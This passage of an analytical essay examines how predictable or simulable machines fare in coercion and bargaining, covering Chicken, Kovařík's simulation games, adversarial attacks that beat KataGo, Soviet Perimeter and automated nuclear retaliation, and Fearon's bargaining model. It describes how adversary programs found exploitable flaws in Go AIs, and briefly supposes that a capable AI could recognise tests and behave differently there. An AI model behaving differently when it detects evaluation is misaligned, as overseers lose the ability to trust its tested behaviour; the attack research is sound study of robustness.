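Transparency therefore helps the first two agents and harms the other three. An agent with an exploitability of 0 can still be unsafe. The agent that always goes straight gives a rival nothing to exploit, but it still crashes into one that didn't check what it would do.

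The third policy can be exploited even though it resembles the defences against commitment that worked earlier. Those defences relied on the assumption that both drivers would swerve if neither had thrown out the wheel. But a rival that has read the policy can keep its wheel and drive straight on, knowing that the machine will give way. To close this gap, the owner has to make the machine go straight slightly more than 10 per cent of the time even when the rival still has its wheel. Human negotiators leave gaps like this too, but a rival with a copy of the machine can search for them systematically.

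### Randomness that the rival can't predict

The agent that goes straight one time in five does well only if the rival can't foresee the draw. Ordinary software calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a rival that copies the program and the seed can predict them. The rival then goes straight whenever it sees that the machine will swerve, which is four times in five, and the machine's average payoff drops from +0.2 to −0.6. A published lottery over disaster would also fail, because the rival would defy the machine only when it knew the draw was harmless.

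A machine could instead draw on physical noise that no copy reproduces. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where the simulator learns only the odds of each move. In rock-paper-scissors, simulating a robot that plays each move a third of the time gives no advantage. But if the robot's owner randomly picks one of three robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, the simulator learns the chosen robot's move and wins. Hiding one battery that always fights among 99 that recalculate is randomisation of this second kind, because chance determines which machine the rival faces.

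Simulation can no longer help both sides in every trust game. In the new version, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If it cooperates, each of them earns $20,000. If it defects, it keeps the loan. Alice can inspect the robot for $2,000, but she learns only how often it cooperates.

Suppose Bob starts with a robot that always cooperates. He can swap it for one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, since Alice would still lend to it. He can keep lowering the rate to 83.3 per cent, where lending gives her 0.833 × $20,000 − 0.167 × $100,000, or nothing on average. Alice would learn this only after spending $2,000 to inspect the robot. She foresees this, so she doesn't inspect it and declines to lend, as she would have done without simulation.

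The problem extends beyond this loan. If the machine sees the other player's move before it acts, and never picks a response when another would be better for both, this kind of simulation can't make both sides better off. This matters for coercion because a military machine could usually see whether the other side had withdrawn or attacked.

Alice does better if she has a more cautious option. Suppose she can also trust the robot partially, which earns her and Bob $10,000 each if the robot cooperates and loses her only $25,000 if it defects. Bob now has to keep the robot's cooperation rate at about 88 per cent, because below that Alice would switch from full to partial trust and he would earn less. At 88 per cent, full trust is worth almost $6,000 to her, so she can still come out ahead after paying $2,000 for an inspection.

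In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sometimes (about 8 per cent of the time with these numbers) submits a robot that always defects, but both players still profit. This works only if the robot cannot distinguish partial trust from full trust, which is easier to arrange with bank accounts than with troops on a border.

Simulation can still help in some games where the players must both trust each other and agree on which of several deals to make. It can also help where exact prediction would do harm. For example, a partner who can learn only the probabilities of the machine's choices can't discover a password it generates at random, so the deal goes ahead.

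In Chicken, the owner of a machine that always goes straight still gains when a rival simulates it, because its move involves no random draw that the simulation could miss. The equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random now survives at any positive simulation cost, because the rival would learn only the 10 per cent probability it already expected. More generally, Kovařík and colleagues show that every equilibrium of the original game survives when simulation has a cost and reveals only the odds.

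### Searching a program for weaknesses

A rival with a copy of the machine may not need to understand its policy. The rival can train a second program against the copy until it finds a strategy that works. Researchers have done this most thoroughly in the board game Go, where programs have long played far better than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacking program, called an adversary, could run any position through KataGo's neural network, as if it could run a copy, but couldn't see the network's internal numbers. It played against a version of KataGo that never changed, learning only from its own moves and using that access to predict KataGo's replies.

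The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, and its training took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained another adversary, whose training took about 14 per cent.

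The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against a version that searched deeply enough to outplay the best humans. When KataGo searched so deeply that a single move could take over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of a game it went on to lose.

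These adversaries were poor Go players that human amateurs could beat. They had found a specific flaw in KataGo that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited in the three years since its release. Their results also set a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take both colours equally often, *v* is 0. A 97.3 per cent win rate then means an exploitability of at least 0.95 out of a possible 1, and a better adversary might raise that figure.

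KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The original adversary never beat the retrained KataGo. But further training, using 8 per cent of the computing power spent on the defence, enabled the adversary to win 92 per cent of games with a slight variation on the same trick. Another adversary found an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

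For the second defence, the researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and retraining. A new adversary, trained without access to any of the intermediate versions, still beat the final one in 81 per cent of games at a moderate search depth, using less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power. The last defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, which language models use, but the ring attack beat that too. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack also works against at least five other top programs.

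The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched deeply. In March 2026 KataGo's creator, David Wu, said in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI, and the Logic of Programming* that KataGo now judged the vast majority of the troublesome positions correctly. He still considered the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many unusual combinations to train on all of them. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. However, the earlier transformer's failure suggests that this alone won't remove the flaw.

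Go is in some ways an easy game to defend, because each turn allows a limited number of moves and the defender was already much better than its attackers at ordinary play. It is also unusually easy to attack, because the attacker can see the whole board and rehearse millions of complete games under the real rules. A rival with a copy of a military system would also have to simulate the crisis around it, and an exploit that depended on a mistake in that simulation might fail the first time it was used in a real crisis.

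### What a copy leaves out

A stolen copy of the machine can become less useful as the original is updated. The adversaries in the nine-round experiment usually lost to versions of KataGo trained after them, although each had beaten earlier versions. A rival that plans around an old version may therefore find that its best strategy no longer works. Updates offer little protection if the rival can also get them, since the attackers in Go needed relatively little computing power to adapt. They offer even less if they don't change the decision rule, because a machine that recalculates at every move will still swerve for a committed rival.

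A rival without an exact copy can practise on a similar system. The second adversary, trained only against KataGo, transferred poorly to other programs, winning 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to perform the trick unaided. He beat Leela Zero, and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by somebody else. Wang and colleagues warned that an attacker might use an open program in this way to prepare an attack on a closed one. If two armed forces built their systems on the same commercial model, each might learn about the other's system by testing its own.

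The copy might also be a fake. Kovařík and colleagues mention that the other party could hand over false source code, or change the code after sharing it. An owner could leak a program that always goes straight while using one that recalculates. In the matrix used here, a calculating rival swerves as long as it thinks the leaked program is more than 10 per cent likely to be the real one. A government whose machine really does go straight has to prove that the program it shows is the one it uses.

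Even a perfect copy doesn't include the information that the real machine will receive. KataGo's opponent sees the same board as KataGo, but a military system would also use secret intelligence, sensor readings and orders. Suppose a machine goes straight whenever its owner's analysts rate the rival's forces as unready in their latest intelligence report. The rival has a copy of the program but hasn't seen the report, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of an "unready" rating. As far as the rival can tell, the machine goes straight at random 30 per cent of the time, so the rival swerves. Secret inputs can therefore protect a machine in the same way as unpredictable randomness, as long as the rival can't see or plant them.

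A capable AI system might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Kovařík and colleagues warn that simulation works only if the agent can't tell it from reality, and they expect this to become harder to arrange as situations grow more complicated and agents more capable. The system might recognise a simulated war from news that is too neat, satellite images that don't match the weather, or a rival that repeats the same threat hundreds of times.

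This matters even if the rival isn't sure it is happening. Suppose the copy swerves in every test. The rival will still keep its steering wheel if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that the real machine will go straight. More tests won't remove that doubt if the machine can recognise all of them.

Finally, the model lets only one player simulate the other, but both sides may have a copy of the other's machine. If each machine decides by running the other, every simulation has to run another simulation inside it, and neither machine reaches a decision unless something interrupts the process. The two machines are then in a commitment race, and the first to stop simulating wins.

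## Automated retaliation as a credible threat

The strongest case that predictable machines are hard to coerce starts from the game of chicken, where a machine that always goes straight gives a rival nothing to exploit, even if the rival has its whole program. A sane leader won't accept a loss of 100 in a nuclear war over an island worth 5. But if the government has connected its missiles to a program that fires when foreign troops land, nobody makes that comparison after the landing. The rival doesn't invade, and the government keeps the island without firing.

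This machine is about as predictable as a machine can be, but it follows a fixed policy and never recalculates. It doesn't need to be intelligent. A simple relay that closes when a sensor trips is a firmer commitment than an AI system that weighs the consequences, because the AI system, like a president, could conclude that retaliation is pointless.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that automating nuclear retaliation can make the threat of it more believable. Governments can also make nuclear threats more believable by putting weapons on high alert, staking a leader's reputation on a public promise or giving junior commanders the authority to launch, but a person still has to decide to fire. The harm a nuclear war would cause doesn't affect what a computer does unless its programmers make it take that harm into account.

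### The doomsday machine

In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all human life if a nuclear weapon hits the country, and nobody can switch it off. Dr. Strangelove, who advises the American president, admires it as "completely credible, and convincing". But as Ellsberg recounts in *Omnicide*, the Soviet leader installed the machine before telling anyone about it, so although it works as designed, it does not deter a rogue American commander from sending a bomber.

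Kubrick borrowed the idea from Herman Kahn, who described it in 1960. Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*. For perhaps $10 billion, the United States would bury a device capable of killing everyone on Earth and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the device would go off. Kahn wrote that, barring problems such as coding errors, this would seem to be the ideal deterrent against a direct attack.

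According to the Hudson Institute, Herman Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. A doomsday machine does well on the first four, but Kahn opposed building one because a single failure would kill too many people and nobody could intervene. He thought most decision-makers would rather run a large risk of surprise attack, or give in to an enemy to the point of surrender, than buy one.

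### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union built a less extreme system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them before they could order a response. Blair (2014) writes that they automated much of the retaliation because they were unwilling to let generals launch on their own authority, which was unacceptable in such a centralised political system.

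Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, pieced together how the system worked from interviews with Russians who designed and operated it, and published an account as *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). The following sequence draws on that account and on what the journalist Nicholas Thompson told NPR in an interview carried by KPBS (2009).

1. In a crisis, the military leadership switches the system on by sending a radio bunker part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
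2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they find any, the system checks whether it can still reach the leadership. If it can, it shuts down and leaves the decision to them.
4. If it can't, a launch order goes out through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.
5. These rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order, and the nuclear missiles launch without any help from their local crews.

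The Soviets rehearsed the last steps of a retaliatory launch on 13 November 1984. A communications rocket took off from Kapustin Yar and relayed the launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and they looked like an ordinary test.

Accounts disagree about how much the system left to people at the fourth step. Blair wrote in 1993 that it needed only a small team to carry out mechanical procedures. Thompson said the ability to launch passed to a junior official in a bunker. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary of a book on Dead Hand, reports that the Soviets designed a fully automatic system, had second thoughts, and left the decision to three duty officers in a globe-shaped concrete bunker. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S.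 Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) shows that former Soviet officials also contradicted one another. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had judged automatic triggers too dangerous and unreliable and stopped developing them, while several others said the Soviets had deployed one for use in crises. The later accounts mostly describe a semi-automatic system, so Perimeter probably wasn't a true doomsday machine.

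If officers did have the final say, they could have refused to retaliate, but even a small chance of retaliation can deter an attack. Suppose an attacker would gain 20 by destroying the Soviet leadership without retaliation, and would lose 100 if the missiles came. The attack stops being worthwhile once the chance of retaliation exceeds about 17 per cent, so officers who would refuse four times out of five would still deter it. They would be much less useful for defending a small island, because the attacker could expect them to ask whether the island was worth a war.

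The Soviets also kept Perimeter secret. George Shultz, the American secretary of state when it entered service, didn't know about it, and neither did the Soviet Union's own arms negotiators. Thompson thought the secrecy was partly habit and partly fear that the Americans would find a way to disable or trick the system. He also argued that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. If radar showed incoming missiles, they might have ten minutes to decide whether to fire before they died. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait to see whether the radar had mistaken a flock of geese for missiles, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real.

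This would make Perimeter more a safeguard against a mistaken launch than a tool of coercion. But the restraint was incomplete. Blair notes that the Soviets also adopted a policy of launching on warning, the hasty response that Perimeter was supposed to make unnecessary.

Russians have since mentioned the system openly. After Dmitry Medvedev alluded to Dead Hand in 2025, Donald Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions.

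### The Estonia experiments

No government is known to have used an automatic launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with surveys. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine is over, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

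Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and that a computer would have the final say. Both groups learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and the second group also learned that the automatic system was on.

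The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the British public. On average, those who read about the automatic system thought Russia was 12.3 percentage points more likely to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line. They were also more reluctant to cross it; 20 per cent strongly opposed doing so, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent of participants supported crossing the line, depending on the kind of threat.

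Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to make Russia seem more threatening and to increase support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. They found no significant difference on any of these, perhaps because an explicit nuclear threat, whether automated or not, had already pushed opinion close to its limit. An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (2025), also compared automated threats with vague ones that never mentioned nuclear use. In that comparison, the automated threat had all three effects, so it could still provoke the target into arming itself.

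Participants in the first study also thought the automatic system was over 13 points more likely to cause a mistaken nuclear launch even if NATO stayed behind the line, which complicates the argument for automation. In the terms used earlier, automation raised *p*, the risk of disaster after defiance, but it raised *s*, the risk after compliance, by at least as much. If the two questions measured risk in the same way, the difference between *p* and *s* didn't grow, and a calculating target would have had no more reason to comply. Participants may have reacted to how dangerous the whole situation seemed, without considering how much safer backing down would make them.

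The second study repeated the experiment in February 2024 with about 1,060 people. It left out the statements about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override. Participants again found the automated threat more credible. They were also more willing to back down, as before, but this time that difference wasn't statistically significant. The effect on behaviour may therefore depend on telling people plainly that no human can intervene.

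In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz presented the second version to 117 members of Parliament. Because the sample was small, each MP considered both threats, in random order. Support for crossing the red line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. But the MPs estimated the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases, and they didn't think accidents were significantly more likely with automation.

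| | First public study (800) | Second public study (about 1,060) | MPs (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia more likely to carry out the threat | yes, by 12.3 points | yes | no difference |
| More willing to back down | yes | not significant | yes, by about 9 points |
| Accident more likely | yes, by over 13 points | yes | no significant difference |

The MPs' answers don't fit the theory well. It predicts that people will back down because they find the threat more believable, but the MPs backed down even though they didn't. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their 39 per cent estimate when a computer was in charge, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that an unprecedented automated threat would give MPs a better excuse to retreat. Either could be true, but a target that only weighed expected losses would treat one 39 per cent risk like any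 other. Seeing both versions may also have shown the MPs what the researchers were comparing, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that supports this kind of design.

In their later article, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest". The studies make it plausible that automation makes a nuclear threat somewhat stronger, but they don't show that it would decide a crisis. Participants were responding to a hypothetical war, with no chance to negotiate, stall or look for another way out.

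### Signalling with autonomy settings

A government can also automate part of its response, or change how much control its machines have during a crisis. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report, drew on a wargame involving AI and autonomous systems. Players changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. In effect, they raised the shared risk of disaster by handing over some control, much as Schelling's man raises it by rocking the rowing boat.

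The machines' speed then led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. The report warned that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. If so, a player who increased autonomy to look tough also made it harder for the opponent to back down safely. The report also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones.

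This was one exploratory game about conventional war, in which people imagined how machines would behave, and AI has changed a great deal since. It is better evidence of how commanders might use autonomy as a signal than of how today's systems would respond to such a signal.

### Making the rival believe it

The rival has to know that the machine exists, and in *Dr. Strangelove* the Soviet leader had not announced it. The rival also has to believe that the machine is switched on and that nobody can stop it. In the Estonia experiments, intelligence agencies confirmed the system, which established much of this belief, but a real government would have to convince its rival.

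The threat can work even if the target doubts that it is automatic. If compliance is safe and a human in charge would never fire, a target with only the island at stake gives way once it thinks there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the threat is really automatic. A target protecting something worth 40 gives way only if it thinks that chance is more than 40 per cent. A doubtful claim of automation could therefore win a small prize more easily than a large one. But Schwartz and Horowitz point out that people are less likely to believe a government would take such a risk when little is at stake.

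The owner has an incentive to convince the rival that nobody can stop the machine while secretly keeping a code to stop it. The rival knows this and will suspect that such a code exists. Publishing the program might help, but it would also help the rival find weaknesses, and it wouldn't prove that the owner couldn't cut the power. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest public announcements, private messages and demonstrations as other ways to persuade a rival. Even a test in which missiles respond to an automatic order wouldn't prove that the owner would let them launch in a real war.

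Schwartz and Horowitz expect a rival to take a threat of automated retaliation more seriously if it comes from a government that is losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust his own officers. A leader caught bluffing about one machine would have more trouble being believed about the next.

### When the machine fires by mistake

A machine that can't reconsider retaliation after an attack would also retaliate after a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a computer error and didn't report an attack to his superiors. The system in the Estonia scenario fires on an early-warning signal, with no officer to judge whether the signal is an error.

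Perimeter had a stricter trigger, which required both signs of actual explosions and a break in communications. Suppose the sensors wrongly report an explosion in one crisis out of 1,000 and the link to the leadership fails in one out of 100. If these faults are independent, they coincide in one crisis out of 100,000. But an earthquake could trigger the seismic sensors and cut the cables at once, which would make the risk much higher.

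The risk of a misfire also grows the longer the machine stays on. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance of firing by mistake each day, the risk is about 1.3 per cent over a thirteen-day crisis and about 31 per cent over a year. Suppose the machine is certain to save the island unless it misfires. An owner who gains 5 by keeping the island and loses 100 in a war then breaks even at a total risk of about 4.8 per cent. The machine reaches that level in seven weeks.

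One remedy is to switch on the automated retaliation system only in a crisis, as the Soviets planned to do with Perimeter. But a rival may then attack before the owner turns it on, or wait for the owner to turn it off, as a rival might with Schelling's roulette wheel.

The rule itself may also be wrong. Somebody has to specify in advance what counts as an attack, and a rival can stay just below that threshold, while an ally's aircraft or a stray missile might cross it. Hackers could also trigger retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a third party might do this to start a war between its enemies.

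### Two machines

Kahn considered what would happen if both sides automated their threats. He imagined a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", whose computer would follow world affairs and enforce a criminal code that the United States had written for the Soviet Union. The machine would blow up the world if the Soviets violated the code. The Soviets would rush to build a machine and publish a code of their own, and the two codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine.

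This resembles Kokotajlo's two AIs with different ideas of fairness, except that Kahn's machines would start a war as soon as both were running. Less ambitious rules could also conflict. One side's machine might fire if enemy bombers take off, while the other's sends up its bombers whenever it detects missile crews preparing to fire. Each rule looks defensive by itself, but with both in place, an exercise could start a war.

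Even if two machines are compatible, a fault in either can start a war. If each has a 1 per cent chance of firing by mistake during a crisis, and each retaliates when the other fires, the chance of an accidental nuclear war is about 2 per cent. Ellsberg regards the existing American and Russian arsenals as doomsday machines made of people, electronics and plans. He similarly argues that two of them on alert against each other are far more dangerous than one.

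### Who would want one

An automated retaliation system can protect whatever its owner chooses, including land the owner has just seized. In the Estonia scenario, Russia seizes territory and then automates its response to any attempt to retake it. NATO must then decide whether to try, knowing that no Russian official could stop the response. If NATO had installed a similar system before the invasion, Russia would have faced the same choice before crossing the border.

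Schwartz and Horowitz mention that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American dead hand, an automated retaliation system, to make sure that the United States could retaliate after an attack on Washington. The threat to retaliate is already fairly believable, since few people doubt that a country would respond to a nuclear attack if it could. Automation mostly protects the ability to respond. Schwartz and Horowitz would rather protect that ability with forces that can survive a first strike, which would leave the decision with people.

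An aggressor has more to gain from automation, because a human leader's threat to start a nuclear war over conquered territory is hard to believe. Kahn expected neither superpower to build a doomsday machine, mainly because both were broadly satisfied with what they had. Schwartz and Horowitz worry about a government that isn't satisfied. They propose a binding agreement against automated launch and sanctions against any state that intelligence agencies find developing it, but they concede that outsiders might not be able to verify compliance.

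## How predictable responses prevent wars of misjudgment, and who gains

An automated launch system gives one response to one act, but most disputes between states could be settled in many ways, and governments usually bargain before they fight. So a machine that deters an attack may still bargain badly.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why governments fight at all. Both sides lose something by fighting, so whatever division of the prize a war produces, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stopped the two sides from finding a deal, not just that the winner thought the war worthwhile.

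Suppose two governments dispute a province worth 1 to each, and a machine bargains for one of them. That government would win a war 60 per cent of the time and lose 0.1 by fighting, so war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to it. The rival would win 40 per cent of the time and also lose 0.1, so war is worth 0.3 to it. Both governments prefer war less than any deal that gives the machine's side between 0.5 and 0.7 of the province.

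Fearon called this interval the bargaining range. He proved that one always exists if fighting is costly, both sides agree on the odds, neither likes gambling for its own sake, and they can divide the prize. Governments can usually do so, if only by adding money to the deal. In 1898, for example, President William McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

### Why governments can't simply ask

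One of Fearon's two main explanations for war is private information combined with a reason to bluff. A government knows more than its rivals do about its own strength and willingness to fight. Both sides could avoid a war by sharing what they know, but a government that would settle for a 0.3 share of what is in dispute gains by pretending it would fight rather than accept less than 0.5. Fearon showed that if a government loses nothing by making an announcement, a rational rival makes the same demand whatever the government announces.

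On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would have said the same thing even if it had meant to back down. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hid how firmly Germany supported Austria so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, may not have realised until 29 July that he needed to give Germany a stronger warning.

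Governments can make their warnings more believable by mobilising troops, signing alliances or staking a leader's reputation on a promise. These steps are convincing because they make war more likely, so a government unwilling to fight would be afraid to take them. A government may therefore run a real risk of a war it doesn't want to prove that it would fight.

If a machine made the decision, its owner could let the rival inspect the machine. The rival would no longer have to guess what the machine would accept, and the owner would not have to mobilise to convince the rival.

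### One offer to a machine that may be weak

Now suppose the rival doesn't know whether the machine's side would lose 0.1 or 0.3 by fighting. If the loss is 0.1, the machine is strong and fights unless it gets at least 0.5. If the loss is 0.3, the machine is weak and accepts 0.3. The rival makes one offer, and the machine accepts it or goes to war. Fearon's model treats a fait accompli the same way.

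If the rival offers 0.5, the machine accepts whether it is weak or strong, and the rival keeps 0.5. If the rival offers 0.3, a weak machine accepts and the rival keeps 0.7, but a strong machine fights, and the war is worth 0.3 to the rival. When the rival thinks the machine is 60 per cent likely to be weak, the low offer is worth 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 on average, so the rival makes it, and war follows 40 per cent of the time. When the rival thinks the machine is only 40 per cent likely to be weak, the low offer is worth 0.46, so the rival offers 0.5. A weak machine then gets 0.2 more than it would have settled for.

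| Chance that the machine is weak | Can the rival see which it is? | Offer | Chance of war | Machine's average | Rival's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | no | 0.3 | 40% | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 60% | yes | 0.3 if weak, 0.5 if strong | 0 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 40% | no | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40% | yes | 0.3 if weak, 0.5 if strong | 0 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Transparency adds 0.08 to the rival's average payoff in both cases. When the machine is probably weak, the gain comes from preventing wars, each of which would destroy 0.2. The machine's side gains nothing, because the rival offers a strong machine exactly what a war would be worth to it. When the machine is probably strong, there is no war to prevent, so the rival's gain comes entirely from the weak machine's share.

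Doubt therefore protects a weak machine in one case and causes a war with a strong one in the other. In this example, transparency prevents the wars but never raises the machine's payoff. Other countries and civilians also gain from the peace, but the table does not include their gains.

A strong machine's owner has no reason to pay to prove its strength, since the machine gets 0.5 either way. The rival would pay up to 0.08 to find out whether the machine is strong. If the machine is probably weak, the owner could sell the rival an inspection for 0.04, and both would gain.

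The owner of a weak machine might prefer to refuse an inspection, but if the owners of strong machines usually allow inspections, the rival will conclude that a machine it can't inspect is weak, and offer 0.3. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a similar situation, in which one party would hold the other to its minimum if it learned the other's type. It finds that a party able to disclose evidence can end up worse off than if it had none.

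### Who makes the offer

The rival takes the whole gain from peace because it makes the only offer. If the machine makes the offer instead, it demands 0.7 and the rival accepts the remaining 0.3. There is no war, and the rival doesn't need to know whether the machine is weak.

The danger then comes from the machine's uncertainty about the rival. If war might be worth only 0.1 to the rival, a strong machine will demand 0.9 whenever it puts the chance of that above 50 per cent. If war is in fact worth more to the rival, war follows, no matter how transparent the machine is.

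If neither side can dictate terms, they might split the gain from peace equally. A strong transparent machine would then get 0.6 and a weak one 0.5, so even the weak one would get well above its minimum.

A machine that has to wait for the rival's offer can also do well if it can bind itself to refuse low ones. If it will visibly reject anything below 0.7, the rival's best offer is 0.7. But if the machine has even slightly overestimated the rival's cost of fighting, the rival will fight instead. For example, if that cost is only 0.05, war is worth 0.35 to the rival, more than the 0.3 it would keep by offering 0.7.

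A minimum of 0.6 is much safer. The rival would win only 40 per cent of wars and lose something by fighting, so war is worth less to it than the 0.4 it would keep by accepting. A calculating rival that agrees about the odds therefore accepts, whatever its losses would be. A weak machine doubles its share from 0.3 to 0.6, and now benefits from a policy that the rival can read.

As in Chicken, a machine that recalculates can't keep to this minimum, and a machine that does keep to it still goes to war if its rival has already committed to offering less.

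### Causes of war that transparency leaves in place

A rival may know exactly what a machine wants and still misjudge how well the machine's forces would fight. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not correct the Russians' mistake by telling them this, because they would have dismissed it as a boast, and revealing its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

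In Fearon's other main explanation, war can happen even when neither side has secrets. Both may see a deal they prefer to war but be unable to trust each other to keep it. A machine that is about to become stronger creates this problem.

Suppose a province yields 1 a year forever, and both sides value each year's yield at 90 per cent of the previous year's, so the province is worth 10 in total. The machine's side sets the terms each year. It would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war today, and a 60 per cent chance after an upgrade due next year. The rival would lose 1 by fighting.

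War today is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to the rival. After the upgrade it will be worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, and the machine will then offer the rival no more than that. Even if the rival gets the entire province this year, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so it attacks now. Both sides would be better off if the rival kept 65 per cent of the province permanently, but nothing would hold the machine's owner to that deal after the upgrade. Transparency could make this war more likely, because the rival can see the upgrade coming.

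An advantage to striking first can have a similar effect. If a strong machine's side would win 75 per cent of wars it started but only 50 per cent of wars the rival started, the machine would need a share of at least 0.65 to hold back, and the rival would need at least 0.4. These shares add up to 1.05, more than the whole province, so under any division at least one side would gain by attacking.

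There is little direct evidence on whether knowing more about a rival's AI calms a crisis. In its 2023 crisis games, CSIS randomly assigned 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, to groups that either knew or did not know how capable the rival's AI was. This knowledge had no statistically significant effect on how they first responded to the crisis. The group that didn't know made more diplomatic approaches and wanted both sides to understand each other's AI better. With so few players, the games could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also tested the effect of knowing the rival's capabilities rather than its decision rule.

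### Strategic ambiguity over Taiwan

Governments sometimes deliberately hide whether they would fight. Under its policy of strategic ambiguity, the United States declines to say whether it would defend Taiwan against a Chinese attack. RAND's *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) says the policy is supposed to provide "dual deterrence". China holds back because the United States might intervene, and Taiwan avoids declaring independence because it can't count on American help.

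A single known probability of American intervention may not restrain both China and Taiwan. Suppose China holds back only if it thinks intervention is at least 70 per cent likely, while Taiwan holds back only if it thinks intervention is less than 50 per cent likely. If both knew the true probability, at least one of them would act. But if neither knew it and each planned for the outcome it feared most, both would hold back.

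In the formal model in *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, American neutrality invites an attack, and a firm promise of protection leads Taiwan to spend less on its own defence. The best policy is ambiguity, which deters China as if the United States would fight, while Taiwan behaves as if the United States would not.

The effect depends on both parties being pessimistic. A calculating agent that assigns a single probability to American intervention would act on that number. The ambiguity would also disappear if software decided whether the United States intervened and both parties could read the odds that it would.

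Promising too much could create moral hazard, where protected parties take more risks. China's past behaviour gives this worry some support. War on the Rocks reports that fear of Taiwanese independence partly drove China's military exercises in 1996 and a near-crisis in 2007 over a Taiwanese referendum on joining the United Nations. If a guarantee of American support encouraged Taiwan to move towards independence, it could provoke the Chinese attack it was meant to prevent.

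However, Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay show in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* that a bolder ally can also deter attack, because it is more willing to fight back. Polls in Taiwan are also evidence against the idea that protection makes people complacent. According to Brookings' *Adapting US Taiwan policy for a new strategic reality*, public support for defence spending, longer conscription and armed resistance depends on believing that the United States would come to Taiwan's aid. If so, doubts about American help weaken Taiwan's own defences.

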